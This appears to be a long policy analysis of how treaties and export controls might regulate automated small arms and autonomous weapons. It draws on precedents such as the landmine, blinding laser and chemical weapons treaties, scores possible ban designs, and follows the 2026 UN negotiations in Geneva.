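Engineers have automated small arms before. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 used the recoil of each shot to load and fire the next, at up to 600 rounds a minute. European armies killed many people with it in colonial wars, but no treaty has banned it. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to prohibit bullets that expand in the body but did not restrict the machine gun.

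The Treaty of Versailles did limit machine guns after the First World War, allowing Germany 792 heavy and 1,134 light ones. The victors imposed this limit on a defeated country without accepting one themselves, and Germany had abandoned it by the mid-1930s.

National laws lasted longer. The United States has required owners to register machine guns since 1934, and since 1986 it has barred civilians from buying newly made ones. Governments kept the automated gun for their armies and restricted civilian ownership, and they may well do the same with automated aiming. But the precedent is incomplete because Maxim automated only loading and firing. The gunner still chose whom to shoot, so nobody had to ask whether a machine should make that choice.

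### Who aims and who fires

The newer systems automate different parts of the gunner's job, and most of them leave the choice of target to a person.

| System | What the machine does | What the human does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 sentry gun, supervised | Detects and tracks people | Decides whether to fire | No |
| SGR-A1, in its reported autonomous mode | Detects, tracks and fires | Switches the mode on beforehand | Yes |
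| "Smart" rifle sight | Tracks the target and times the shot | Picks the target and holds the trigger | No |
| Machine gun in Iran, 2020, as reported | Corrects the aim | Identifies the target and fires | No |
| Armed ground robots in Ukraine | Steady the gun, and in some models track a target | Steers, picks the target and fires | Not as units normally use them |

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1 in 2006 for the border with North Korea. It combines daylight and thermal cameras with a light machine gun, and can request a password from an approaching person. Brookings says it "reportedly" has an optional fully autonomous mode, but a company spokesman denied in 2010 that it could fire by itself. As with a drone that has both modes, outsiders cannot tell from the hardware whether it can. The border zone is an unusually easy place to use such a machine, because almost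 nobody has permission to be there. Even so, a North Korean soldier trying to defect would look much like an infiltrator on camera.

Armies already use the rifle sights routinely. With the SMASH sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, a soldier marks a target on the display and squeezes the trigger. The sight then holds back the shot until its software calculates that it will hit. The British Army ordered 225 of these sights in 2023 for £4.6 million, or about £20,000 each, mainly to shoot down small drones.

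In 2013 the American company TrackingPoint began selling civilians a rifle that worked in a similar way. Two years later the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger hacked one through its wireless connection and altered its calculations so that the bullet hit a different target from the one the shooter had chosen. They could not make the rifle fire, because a person had to pull the trigger by hand. That is a good safeguard, but a small motor could pull the trigger instead.

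Reports about the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 often mention a "killer robot". According to a 2021 *New York Times* investigation, Israeli agents hid a remotely operated machine gun in a parked pickup truck, and someone in another country fired it. Software adjusted the aim for the satellite link's 1.6-second delay, the shaking of the truck and the speed of Fakhrizadeh's car. Brookings notes that the gun reportedly missed his wife, who was inches away. Iranian officials said the software played a larger role and had zoomed in on his face. Israel has never officially described the operation. If the newspaper is right, the software helped a person aim but did not choose the target.

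Ukrainian brigades use small tracked or wheeled vehicles with mounted machine guns. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and sent no infantry in the first assault. Operators drive these vehicles and fire the guns by remote control. Some manufacturers advertise software that finds and follows targets, with a person still giving the order to fire. Most accounts come from the brigades and manufacturers, who have reason to make the robots sound impressive.

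### Is an aiming kit a weapon, a part or software?

The existing agreements cover the gun in each of these systems, because a machine gun is the same item of trade whether the buyer gives it to a soldier or mounts it on a robot. A kit that turns an ordinary gun into an automated one is a harder case. For example, a company might export a camera, a small computer and a motor for the trigger to a buyer who already has the rifle.

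The Tracing Instrument defines small arms and light weapons as portable weapons that use an explosive to expel a projectile, so the box, which expels nothing, is not a small arm.

An aiming kit probably isn't a part either. Under the Firearms Protocol, a part must be specifically designed for a firearm and essential to its operation, like a barrel or a bolt, and the rifle works without the kit. The drafters made one exception by naming silencers, which a gun does not need, so parties could in principle add aiming kits in the same way. The Arms Trade Treaty covers parts only if the exporter supplies them in a form from which the buyer could assemble the weapon. Software is missing from all four agreements.

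Export controls cover somewhat more than treaties do. The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list includes weapon sights with electronic image processing, so a company in a member state would normally need a licence to export a factory-made smart sight. A separate entry covers software specially designed for listed equipment. But nobody needs a licence to download image-recognition code that is already public, and a general-purpose camera and computer do not become a weapon sight until somebody mounts them on a gun, as hobbyists have done. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off access for an engineer who had connected its model to a motorised rifle that moved and fired on spoken commands, which no treaty or export rule had prevented him from building.

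Ground robots are easier to classify. The United States has clarified that whether a person or a computer controls a ground vehicle, and how, does not affect whether it belongs on the US munitions list (Federal Register, 2025). An armed robot can therefore need a licence because it is an armed vehicle. The Arms Trade Treaty takes its minimum definition of an armoured combat vehicle from the UN Register. A vehicle without room for a squad meets that definition only if it has armour and a gun of at least 12.5 mm. An armoured robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun would qualify even though it has no crew. If it carried the more common 7.62 mm gun, the treaty would apply only to the gun.

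These rules apply equally to remote-controlled and autonomous robots, although a software update could make a remote-controlled robot autonomous.

### What the UN small-arms meetings discussed

UN experts on small arms have discussed new technology for fifteen years, but not automation. They discussed modular guns, whose owners can swap major parts, and guns with plastic frames in 2011, and 3D printing in 2015. In June 2024 a review conference of the Programme of Action set up a technical expert group whose mandate names those three subjects. According to UNODA's *Open-Ended Technical Expert Group*, the group's first session, on 4 and 5 June 2026, had one panel on the problems they cause, one on opportunities and one on international assistance.

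The group's chair, Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone, summarised the discussion for the wider small-arms meeting that week. The United Nations' automatic transcript (2026) mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to find guns, such as with software that flags concealed weapons at postal hubs. An observer's account, Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), calls it surprising that there was "little discussion of artificial intelligence or drones". Campaigners had not pressed the subject much either. *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026), a factsheet from the international campaign network IANSA, describes fingerprint locks that restrict who can fire a gun but has no section on guns that fire automatically.

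The most likely reason is that the work is divided between forums. The Programme of Action deals with illegal trade, and the guns criminals use are stolen, home-made or smuggled ones with ordinary triggers. Delegates could reasonably think that military automation belongs in the CCW talks. But the CCW group has concentrated on how armed forces use autonomous weapons, so perhaps neither forum covers a kit sold to private buyers.

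The United States and Iran objected to various paragraphs of the final document in June, but disagreement about automated guns was not the obstacle. The American objections concerned subjects such as gender, environmental crime and technology transfer, and Iran's included the references to maritime trafficking. The meeting then adopted the document by 128 votes to one, with one abstention. *‘We Have Lawyers’* says that the United States formally objected to the whole document, but in the transcript Iran asked for a vote on the whole, while the American delegate dissociated the United States from particular paragraphs.

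Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, admitted at the group's opening session that the small-arms process had moved more slowly than the technology, according to another transcript from the United Nations (2026). In 2015 the experts noted that 3D printers could make working guns but cost too much for ordinary people. By 2026 illegal printed guns had appeared around the world. The expert group will next meet in 2028 and has until 2030 to agree on recommendations by consensus. If aiming kits become cheap as fast as printers did, they could be in wide use before the group first discusses them.

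The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have at least discussed a related gap. During their 2026 preparations, the Small Arms Survey, working with Panama and a UN research institute, pointed out that the treaty does not cover uncrewed maritime systems. Some delegations wanted an informal technical group on the treaty's scope, while others worried about cost and duplication. The August conference only asked an existing working group to keep discussing scope and to consider whether an informal group would be useful.

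### Listing the kits

Governments could start by adding aiming kits to more export lists. The Arms Trade Treaty encourages its parties to apply it to the widest possible range of weapons, so any party could do this now. Making this compulsory would take an amendment, which needs a three-quarters majority of the parties present and voting if they cannot reach consensus. If all 91 parties that attended in August 2026 voted, 69 votes would be enough. The amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, and the United States and Russia would remain outside the treaty.

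The practical gain might be small. Control Arms finds that only 53 parties regulate parts and components as the treaty requires, and that most of those parties are in the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement. They are largely the countries that already control smart sights. The other 65 parties would have to add a rule about electronic accessories when they do not yet control barrels and receivers.

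American law offers a useful model for the wording. It counts a part designed solely to convert a gun into a machine gun as a machine gun, even if the owner has not fitted it. A government could similarly count a kit designed to let a gun fire without a person as an automated weapon, and could then prosecute the seller before anyone builds the finished weapon. But a kit maker could try to avoid this definition by leaving a button for the user to press. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the machine gun law does not cover a bump stock, an attachment that lets a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, because the trigger still works once for each shot.

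Laws can sometimes restrict software. Some states told the expert group that they had made it a crime to distribute, download or possess digital designs for 3D-printed guns. But the design of a pistol frame has one obvious purpose, whereas code that recognises a person in a video is also used in cars, doorbells and cameras. Governments could ban the few programs written specifically to fire a gun, but would have to leave the rest legal.

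### Marking and tracing them

Serial numbers on kits would help police find out who let a factory-made kit reach a criminal or an armed group. Interpol already has more than 2 million records of lost, stolen or trafficked firearms, according to a speech in a United Nations transcript, and its tracing database can also hold the serial numbers of individual gun parts.

Experience with modular and plastic guns suggests that marking removable automation kits would not be simple. When a gun combines marked parts from several makers, investigators may record the wrong number, and a kit would add another marked part. Marks on plastic wear off or come off easily, so manufacturers usually put the number on a small metal plate set into the frame. Nicolin and colleagues report that criminals have removed some of these plates without ruining the gun. A kit with a plastic case would have the same problem.

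The larger difficulty is that the number would identify the box but not the software that controls how it behaves. Someone who copied that software onto another computer would have a working kit with no number. Marking is still worth doing for expensive military sights, which only a few companies make, but it would reveal little about home-made systems.

### A rule about machines that target people

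A third possibility is to restrict what automated weapons may target rather than the equipment itself. Brookings suggests that a treaty might cover only anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning, because they would have trouble telling farmers from soldiers. Such a treaty would exempt anti-missile guns on ships, which major powers are least willing to give up.

The idea suits small arms better than most. Nobody would have to count a billion guns or decide which states may have them. Soldiers could keep their smart sights, since a person picks the target, and armies could keep automating guns that shoot down drones, where much of the military demand now lies. The sentry gun would be lawful only when a guard makes the decision, which would rule out its reported autonomous mode. If the manufacturer's denial is true, South Korea would not have to change anything.

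But the reference to machine learning would be a mistake. A sentry gun that fires at anything warm and moving needs no machine learning, so the treaty would not cover it, even though such a gun would be worse than a trained model at telling a farmer from a soldier. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans avoids this problem because it applies whatever technology the weapon uses.

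As with drones, enforcement would depend on evidence collected after an attack, and investigators could not tell from the bullets whether a guard or a program had fired them.

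## Treaties of other kinds: mines, blinding lasers, chemical and biological weapons

Other treaties ban a weapon for every party, so they need no list of permitted holders. They can still limit the weapon's spread by forbidding parties to sell it or give it away. Four such treaties, on blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons, are common models for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

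### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed to ban the use and transfer of these weapons, before any army had used them widely. The agreement required consensus under the CCW's rules, and the United States, Russia and China have all accepted the ban.

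The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and sets no limit on a laser's power. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, argues that by focusing on intended use the drafters avoided having to predict how the technology would develop. The 1899 ban on poison gas instead defined the weapon technically, as gas released by projectiles, and that wording allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

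Armies also gave up very little by accepting the ban. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, points out that it permits "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. American troops in Iraq used them in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. Crootof therefore considers the protocol a poor precedent for autonomous weapons, some of which do things that no other weapon can.

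### Landmines

The CCW talks on landmines in the mid-1990s produced only modest limits because the states that used mines most would not agree to more. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states in Ottawa. At the end, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A coalition of small and middle powers then wrote the treaty with campaigners' help, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

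Parties to the Ottawa Convention may never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. They report on their progress, but no inspectors check the reports. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

The mine ban treaty was possible because its supporters went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Crootof notes that the United States had been one of the first to push for a ban and might have joined if the other governments had allowed certain exceptions, but they preferred a simple rule to American membership.

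The rule looks simple because the drafters put the complicated parts into the definitions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a longer study by the same two analysts. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments agreed in the same way, bans weapons that scatter small bombs. But Australia made sure that the definition left out an artillery shell it owned, which releases two anti-tank submunitions.

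One condition for this exemption is that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target. The drafters wanted to spare civilians from bombs that scatter over a wide area and often fail to explode, so they treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a point in its favour. This is awkward for campaigners who cite the convention as a model for banning autonomous weapons.

### Chemical weapons

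The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties and much stronger checks. Parties with chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States was the last declared holder to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

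| Schedule | Peaceful uses | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Some, on a small scale | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, possible inspections above 200 |

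A state cannot avoid the convention by inventing a chemical that is not on the lists. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A state may be allowed to keep a few grams of a nerve agent in a laboratory that tests gas masks, but not ten tonnes in a warehouse.

Graded lists would allow strict rules for the most dangerous autonomous systems and light ones for civilian technology. But the inspections depend on quantities, which mean little for software that anyone can copy.

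Governments could agree on this convention partly because most of them feared chemical weapons more than they valued them. Scharre and Lamberth note in the CNAS version of their study that gas still has military uses, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their sight and breathing and make them shoot less accurately. For most states, the suffering gas causes and the risk of retaliation outweigh this advantage. Syria's government was an exception. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, but later used chemical weapons again against opponents who could not retaliate in kind.

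### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping biological agents that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union broke the convention with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the real cause only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

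The convention was possible without inspections because the major powers expected little from biological weapons and, as Trager argues, already had nuclear weapons to serve the same purpose. The lack of inspections mattered less than it might have, because no state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1972. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to uphold, because armies at war use drones every day.

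### Why some agreements hold

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Governments find arms control desirable when a weapon's perceived "horribleness" outweighs its military value. A weapon can be horrible because it causes cruel injuries, harms civilians, or threatens political or military stability. Military value matters most. States have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible than chemical ones, because nothing else is as effective.

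Feasibility depends on four things:

- a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden
- the ability of armed forces to comply with the rule in practice
- some way for states to see whether others are complying
- the number of states that must take part, where fewer is better

Submarines illustrate the second condition. Before the First World War, the law required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but stopped because surfacing exposed its submarines to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. A rule that a person must approve every drone attack could fail for the same reason if jamming cuts the radio link and the enemy's drones can attack without one.

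Rules that armies can break by accident are also fragile. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A machine that misidentifies its target could set off a similar escalation.

In wartime, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare", although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after their enemy had violated it.

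An appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's study lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban, with an assessment of each.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least some success | 29 | Blinding lasers, chemical weapons, the NPT |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | The treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on the size of navies, 1922–36 |
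| Failed | 6 | The crossbow, submarines, the bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on poisoned or burning arrows |

A new treaty's chance of working is probably lower than 29 out of 44, because the list leaves out the many weapons that governments never seriously tried to control. It also includes some easy cases, such as weapons on the moon, which nobody was about to put there. The authors also describe arms control as the exception.

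The type of rule seems to matter. All four attempts to limit proliferation, including the NPT and the Missile Technology Control Regime, had some success. Of the three entries that regulate how militaries use a weapon without banning it, those on submarines and on landmines under the CCW failed, and the one on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Three cases prove little, but they fit the paper's argument that a complete ban holds better in war than a rule with exceptions.

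The proliferation cases also give limited support to Trager. Scharre and Lamberth think such agreements can at best slow the spread of a technology, and that the NPT did well because a nuclear bomb is hard to build. In their later article, they say a regime to "bottle up" AI is unlikely to succeed.

### Crootof's eight factors

Crootof studied bans only, and found eight conditions that make success more likely:

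- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- it is inherently indiscriminate
- it is not very effective
- armies can achieve the same aim in another way
- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules cover the same weapon or a similar one
- the public is concerned and campaigners are active
- enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon

Both lists include military value and clarity, but they differ on horror. Scharre and Lamberth treat it as half of the case for arms control. Crootof finds that campaigners have called nearly every weapon cruel or indiscriminate, so the argument does little by itself to make a ban succeed, though it may help indirectly by arousing public concern. Nuclear weapons support her view, since the states that have them have not accepted a ban despite the horror they cause.

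They also differ about exceptions. Crootof thinks narrow bans are more successful because states give up less, while Scharre and Lamberth stress simplicity, which exceptions tend to undermine. The landmine treaty's supporters chose a simple rule, which stigmatised the weapon but kept the United States from joining.

Scharre and Lamberth treat checking compliance as a separate condition, whereas Crootof mentions it mainly as a benefit of clear wording. Scharre and Lamberth's list is more useful here for autonomous weapons, because even a perfectly clear rule about software may be impossible to check. Crootof's list is better on campaigners, because Scharre and Lamberth do not list them separately, although they call the campaigners' influence on the mine and cluster munition bans undoubted.

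### Scoring autonomous weapons

The table combines the two lists and applies them to a ban on all autonomous weapons and to three narrower bans. "Helps" means the factor makes a lasting ban more likely. The scores are rough judgments, and some factors matter more than others.

| Factor | All autonomous weapons | Weapons aimed at people | Unpredictable weapons | Autonomous nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
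| Military value | Hurts | Mixed | Helps | Helps |
| Other ways to do the job | Hurts | Mixed | Helps | Helps |
| Perceived horror | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Clear line | Hurts | Mixed | Hurts | Helps |
| Ability to comply in war | Hurts | Mixed | Mixed | Helps |
| Checking | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |
| Number of states needed | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Helps |
| Earlier rules | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Mixed |
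| Campaigning | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Mixed |
| Commitment of military powers | Hurts | Hurts | Mixed | Mixed |

Military value counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons. Ships need guns that react faster than a person, and a drone that needs no radio link can keep attacking through jamming. No other weapon does either job as well. The evidence on horror is mixed. Many people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill repugnant, but, as Crootof observes, a bullet from a robot causes the same wound as one from a soldier. She also argues that armies already use some autonomous weapons lawfully, so such weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

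The line is unclear for the reasons that have troubled the negotiators in Geneva. Crootof points out that states will not join a ban if its definition covers weapons in service today, and that the ban will change nothing if it covers only very advanced machines. She also cites Nicolas Marsh, who noticed that a very high threshold weakens one of the campaigners' objections. They say machines cannot make ethical judgments as people do, but a machine that reasoned like a person presumably could.

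Crootof judged in 2015 that only the strength of the campaign favoured a ban. Many more governments support one now, but the states that make the most advanced weapons remain an obstacle. Battlefield use since then has probably strengthened the military argument against a ban.

A narrower ban could cover only autonomous weapons that target people, and would still allow ship-defence guns, radar-hunting munitions and anti-tank drones. Armies would lose some capability, since drones in Ukraine hunt infantry as well as vehicles, but they could still use drones against infantry if a person chose the target. Such a ban would fairly clearly cover a sentry gun, but it is less clear whether it would cover a drone that attacks a truck with soldiers inside. The ban could define weapons by their design, as the laser protocol does, and cover those designed to recognise and attack people. Investigators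 might then find the forbidden target profile in a captured drone, as Ukrainian experts say they found code for recognising objects in captured Russian drones, but they could not rule it out in drones they had not captured.

Crootof saw no directly relevant precedent for regulating autonomous weapons in general. But the landmine ban is a precedent for regulating those that target people, because a mine also attacks people without a soldier deciding to fire.

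Unpredictable weapons would be the easiest to condemn but perhaps the hardest to define. No commander wants a weapon that may attack the wrong side, and the law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can control. But predictability is a matter of degree. A drone that makes one mistake in a thousand on a clear day may make fifty in a thousand in fog, and its owner keeps secret the test results that would show this. Most states could sign a ban on unpredictable weapons without changing anything, by declaring that all their weapons were predictable.

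**Autonomous nuclear launch.** A ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons scores best. Only nine states would need to join, and the rule fits in a sentence. A leader who fears losing control of the arsenal already has good reason to want it. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main difficulty is checking compliance. The CNAS study notes that an adversary probably could not observe how a state uses AI in its nuclear command system. States may also be tempted to automate launch for military reasons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although it reportedly left the last decision to officers in a bunker. A ban would be valuable, but it would not cover drones.

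### Three designs for a treaty

The ICRC's proposal comes closest to combining these narrower bans. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit the types of target and how long, how widely and in what situations the weapons operate. For example, states might use them only where no civilians are present. Operators would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

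Under this design, the major powers would give up much less than under a full ban. The restrictions are its weaker half, because rules on use have the worst record in Scharre and Lamberth's list. A navy defending a ship in the open sea could easily comply, but an army in a ruined town would find it much harder to keep its drones away from civilians, and might stop trying if the enemy stopped.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed a broader treaty in 2020 that borrowed from earlier disarmament and human rights treaties. It would create a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It would ban weapons that select and engage targets without such control, as well as weapons that identify people by data such as weight, heat or sound. For all other weapons that select and engage targets, states would have to ensure that operators understood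 the system, could intervene, and used it within limits of time and place.

Requiring meaningful human control over every weapon has the moral simplicity that helped the landmine campaign. This principle would also adapt to new technology better than a list of banned machines. But governments would disagree about what "meaningful" requires, and each could decide that its own weapons met the standard. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people leaves less room for interpretation.

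Zachary Kallenborn has proposed sorting weapons into tiers, like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with stricter rules for riskier weapons. He considers drone swarms and autonomous weapons that carry nuclear, chemical or biological agents especially dangerous. Under such a scheme, the top tier might ban those outright, a middle tier might require states to declare and test large armed drones, and the lowest might set only good-practice guidelines for ship-defence guns.

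Tiers would let governments agree on the worst weapons without first settling the status of every missile. A tiered treaty could also include a non-proliferation rule, such as a ban on selling middle-tier weapons to states outside the treaty. Tiers would be harder to apply to drones than to chemicals, which stay on their schedules, because a software update can move a drone up a tier.

Crootof suggests a framework treaty to which states would add protocols over time, a structure that could accommodate any of these designs. She doubts that governments could agree on one comprehensive treaty, because they do not yet know what autonomous weapons will be able to do, whereas they understood chemical weapons well by 1993. With protocols, states could agree early on weapons aimed at people while they continued to negotiate about the rest. But a state could also join the framework and refuse every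 protocol that would constrain it.

### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

Since 2025, states that fear an invasion have been leaving the humanitarian bans. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so, according to Mines Action Canada. That month the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention because of the threat from Russia, as ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* reported. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

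Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Among the departing states, Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Lithuania and Finland hope to supply mines to Ukraine, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

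Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a party that is at war when its six-month notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Instead, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty does not allow suspension. The campaigners' annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Russia, which never joined, has used them widely.

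Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that many governments had probably felt after the Cold War that they were giving up weapons they did not use anyway, and that Russia's neighbours might reconsider. They also argued that mines which deactivate themselves would reduce the danger to civilians. The five states had accepted a rule that their most likely enemy rejected, and they left the treaty once they took the danger of war seriously. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put them in the same position, and they might need these weapons more than mines.

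Defenders of the treaty reply that mines add little to a modern defence. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, leaving gives these countries only one new option, and it could harm their own citizens more than it harms an enemy. Human Rights Watch considers the risk to civilians unnecessary, and reports in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that 101 Nobel laureates appealed to governments to uphold the treaty. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, regrets the erosion of a 30-year-old norm against mines.

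The casualty figures support them on the danger to civilians. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84% were civilians. The withdrawals did not cause this, since none took effect until the last days of the year. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, accounted for half the total. Many of the victims in Syria were returning home after the fighting ended.

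The treaty has also kept nearly all its members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, and 162 states are still bound by it. Lebanon joined even though Israel had invaded it in 2024, but one threatened state joining while five others left is weak evidence that a ban can hold where armies most want the weapon. The best argument against mines is that they stay in the ground and kill the defending country's own people for decades. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would lack that argument, because a drone that has exploded does not go on killing people.

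## The negotiations and what blocks them

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 without agreeing on any binding rules. Delegates have argued mainly about how armies may use the weapons and whether new law is needed, and have said little about non-proliferation.

### Ten years of talks

The parties to the CCW agreed in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up the GGE at a review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which created no new obligations. They affirm, among other things, that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

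Pressure for a treaty grew in 2023, although Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the US State Department still thought it was "not the right time" to negotiate one. In October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In November the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether that instrument would be binding. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December, with 152 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The United States voted for it, while Russia and India voted against. The resolution committed governments to little, since it mainly asked Guterres to collect their views.

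### The report of 4 September 2026

The GGE met for ten days a year and could adopt its report only by consensus. Reuters reported that most delegations supported a draft by the group's last week, but that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Two diplomats told Reuters that Washington had formally asked at least six governments to support its position. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

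The group adopted a shorter text on 4 September. It contains the description of the weapons in paragraph 25 and a requirement for control and human judgment. When delegates met again a week later to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, several listed provisions missing from the text. Ireland regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that investigators be able to trace how they were used. It also wanted the passages on ethics and on the legal review of modified weapons. Brazil regretted that the report did not recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

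According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the American delegate at the same meeting described the report as a major success and said the group had simply run out of time on some questions, including when modified weapons need a review. Ireland, by contrast, saw the outcome on that passage as a loss.

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus what to do next. The ICRC's delegate argued that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that therefore the only sensible step was to write the instrument. Brazil had already made a similar appeal on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria on behalf of the African parties. By Ireland's count, these states made up a majority of the CCW's members.

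### Two draft mandates and a vote

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

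A day later Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, circulated a similar draft with a slower timetable. It also aimed at a protocol, and provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028. Schialer may have hoped that the extra year would make the mandate easier for reluctant governments to accept.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, with nine abstentions and five votes against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A similar resolution in November 2025 received 156 votes in favour and five against, with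 eight abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The vote shows that few governments openly oppose negotiations, but it overstates support for a treaty. An "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote yes without wanting binding rules. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own report, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), lists 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, fewer than voted yes.

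### Five days and a night in Geneva

The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia had complained for several years about non-governmental and regional organisations that attend as observers. In September it objected to their "accusatory, politicized statements" against states, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Before the conference, a senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

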